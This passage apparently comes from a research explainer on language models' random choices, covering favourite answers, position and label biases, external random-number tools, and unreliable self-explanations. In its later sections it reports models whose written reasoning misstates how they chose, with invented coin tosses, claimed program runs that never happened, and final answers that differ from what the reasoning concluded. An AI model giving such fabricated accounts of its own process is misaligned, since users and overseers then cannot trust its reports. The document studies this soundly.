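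Researchers also disagree about whether the base model already contains the favourite. *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics* (2026) reports that a favourite in one company's base model can predict what a different company's model settles on after tuning. Parikh likewise found that, among the most popular answers in each category, base models already ranked the overall favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. But Ansari found that the base model often failed to predict the favourite number. The base version of Qwen3-1.7B favoured 17, while the tuned version gave 15 a probability of 99.3% and almost never gave 17. Base models may have clearer favourites among trees than among numbers, though that wouldn't explain the Qwen result.

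Parikh traced "serendipity" through the training of one open model, OLMo 3.1 32B. The base model never gave the word in 199 answers. After the first stage of tuning, in which the model learns from example conversations, it gave the word in 14% of its answers, and later stages reduced this to 2%. The example conversations include an imaginary tool that returns random words, most often "serendipity", which appears 21 times. These examples are a plausible source, but Parikh points out that this is only a correlation. Training the model again without them would test whether they are the cause.

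The effect of the prompt's layout is easier to establish, because experimenters can change the layout and nothing else. Foster's swaps show that the order of the options affects the answers, and the letters used as labels matter too. When Nemotron answered immediately, it chose an option 48 percentage points more often if the option was labelled Z than if it was labelled W. *Failure to Mix* (2025) separated the effect of position from that of the word by putting each word in both places. It found that Qwen 3 was strongly biased towards the first place, while nearly all the models chose "1" more often than "0" in either place. These experiments don't explain why one model favours the first place and another the second. Even a single model can favour different places in different tasks, as Gemini did when it took the first letter in the matching game and usually the second option in the coin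 task.

### Swapping the order and using an outside generator

Telling a model to be less predictable doesn't help much. When Jang and colleagues added "Do not pick 42" to the request, GPT-4o gave 37 in 52% of its answers. They also tried naming the bias, giving examples and asking for step-by-step reasoning, but none made the model follow the requested probabilities. Showing a model its earlier answers can even out the totals, but it makes the next answer easier to guess. In 48 series, Gemma 4 made ten fifty-fifty choices between two letters while able to see its earlier choices in that series. All 48 contained exactly five of each letter, whereas a fair coin would split evenly in about 12 of 48.

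Asking in both orders is a useful check. If the model takes the same product both times, it may prefer that product, but a model picking at random would do so half the time, so one swap is weak evidence. With five answers in each order, a random picker would name the same product all ten times in only one case in 512. If the answers follow the position instead, the swap has revealed that habit but not whether the model prefers either product. Averaging over orders also has limits. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) describes earlier work in which averaging made answers more stable partly because the model settled on the same wrong option each time.

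The better remedy for a tie is to make the random draw outside the model. Foster gave the six models a tool that returned a random number between 0 and 1. In the task with stated probabilities, Haiku missed its targets by an average of 16.8 percentage points without the tool and 2.1 with it. A perfect randomiser would have missed by about 2.5 with so few trials. The other five models improved by similar amounts.

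The model still has to decide which numbers stand for which option, as the shopper did with the sides of her coin. For instance, it could decide that anything below 0.5 means J. It should do this before it sees the number.

A model with a tool for drawing random numbers may not use it. Gemma 4 drew a random number in 98% of the tied games but in only 7% of the games with unequal prizes. A model may also write a short program to make the draw, but *The Illusion of Stochasticity in LLMs* warns that such programs often set a fixed seed, which would make every run give the same "random" number. It is safer for the user's own software to make the draw and pass the result to the model.

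### What a model's reasoning reveals about its picks

Foster searched the models' written reasoning for the word "arbitrary" and its variants. In the tied games that models played as matchers for the $200 prize, it appeared in 98.5% of Qwen3.8's replies and 96.5% of Nemotron's. The word describes the tie fairly, because nothing about the letters made one better. But a reader couldn't tell from it that both models took the first letter nearly every time.

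The reason a model gives sometimes can't fully explain its choice. Foster read 20 replies in which Haiku played as the mismatcher in games with unequal prizes. In all 20, Haiku worked out the ideal random mixture of the two options, then chose one outright. It chose the option called Right in ten replies, citing that option's larger share of the mixture, and Left in the other ten, citing the two players' combined winnings. Both considerations were available every time, so neither explains why Haiku chose a particular option in a given reply. Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers gave a similarly incomplete explanation when they praised the softness of identical stockings.

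Still, the stated reason may have affected the choice. Written reasoning can change a model's answer, as it did when Gemma 4 stopped taking the first letter and took the better prize. Writing that combined winnings should decide probably makes a model more likely to answer "Left". But this doesn't explain why it wrote that sentence, which a random draw many tokens earlier could have determined.

Other reports are wrong about how the model chose. In the task with stated probabilities, 64.5% of Gemma 4's replies described the result of an imaginary coin toss or random draw. If those draws had worked like real ones, Gemma 4 would have taken the less likely letter about 666 times in the 3,840 trials with unequal probabilities, but it never did.

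Coronado-Blázquez (2025), in *Deterministic or probabilistic?*, found that a small version of DeepSeek-R1, an early reasoning model, often claimed in its reasoning to have run a program that it had no means of running. It sometimes made up a birthday or phone number to use as a source of randomness. The reasoning often ended on one number and the model then output another, so someone who read all of the reasoning would have predicted the wrong pick.

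### Tracing a pick inside the model

Designers who have a model's weights can compute the chance of every answer before the model gives one, as Ansari did, instead of relying on what the model writes about itself. They also have to match the numerical format. When Ansari ran the same models at temperature zero on two machines with different formats, the most likely number changed in 8 of 125 comparisons. Ansari attributes these changes to near ties that rounding reversed.

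Predicting a pick is easier than tracing it to a part of the model. Jang and colleagues' experiment with partial tuning shows that the change in the weights causes the narrowing, but that change covers the whole model. *Bits or permutations?* describes a more targeted method, reducing a model's bias towards certain answer positions by removing some of its parameters. Parameters whose removal weakens the bias contribute to it, although they may do other things as well. This is evidence about the bias in general and doesn't explain any single pick.

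An outsider can learn a good deal about how a model picks without access to its weights. Bruckner studied 165 models using only their answers, for less than $35 in total. Foster estimated that an opponent who had studied earlier answers could beat four of the six models by about 4% to 14% more than in ideal play, even when the models had access to the random-number tool.

The hardest thing to explain is why a model has its particular favourite. Asked for a number from 1 to 30, the tuned Gemma 3 model answers 17 almost every time. Before tuning, it gave 17 slightly less often than it gave the other numbers on average. Something in the tuning changed this, but the text used to tune the model is not public, so Ansari could not search it for the cause.
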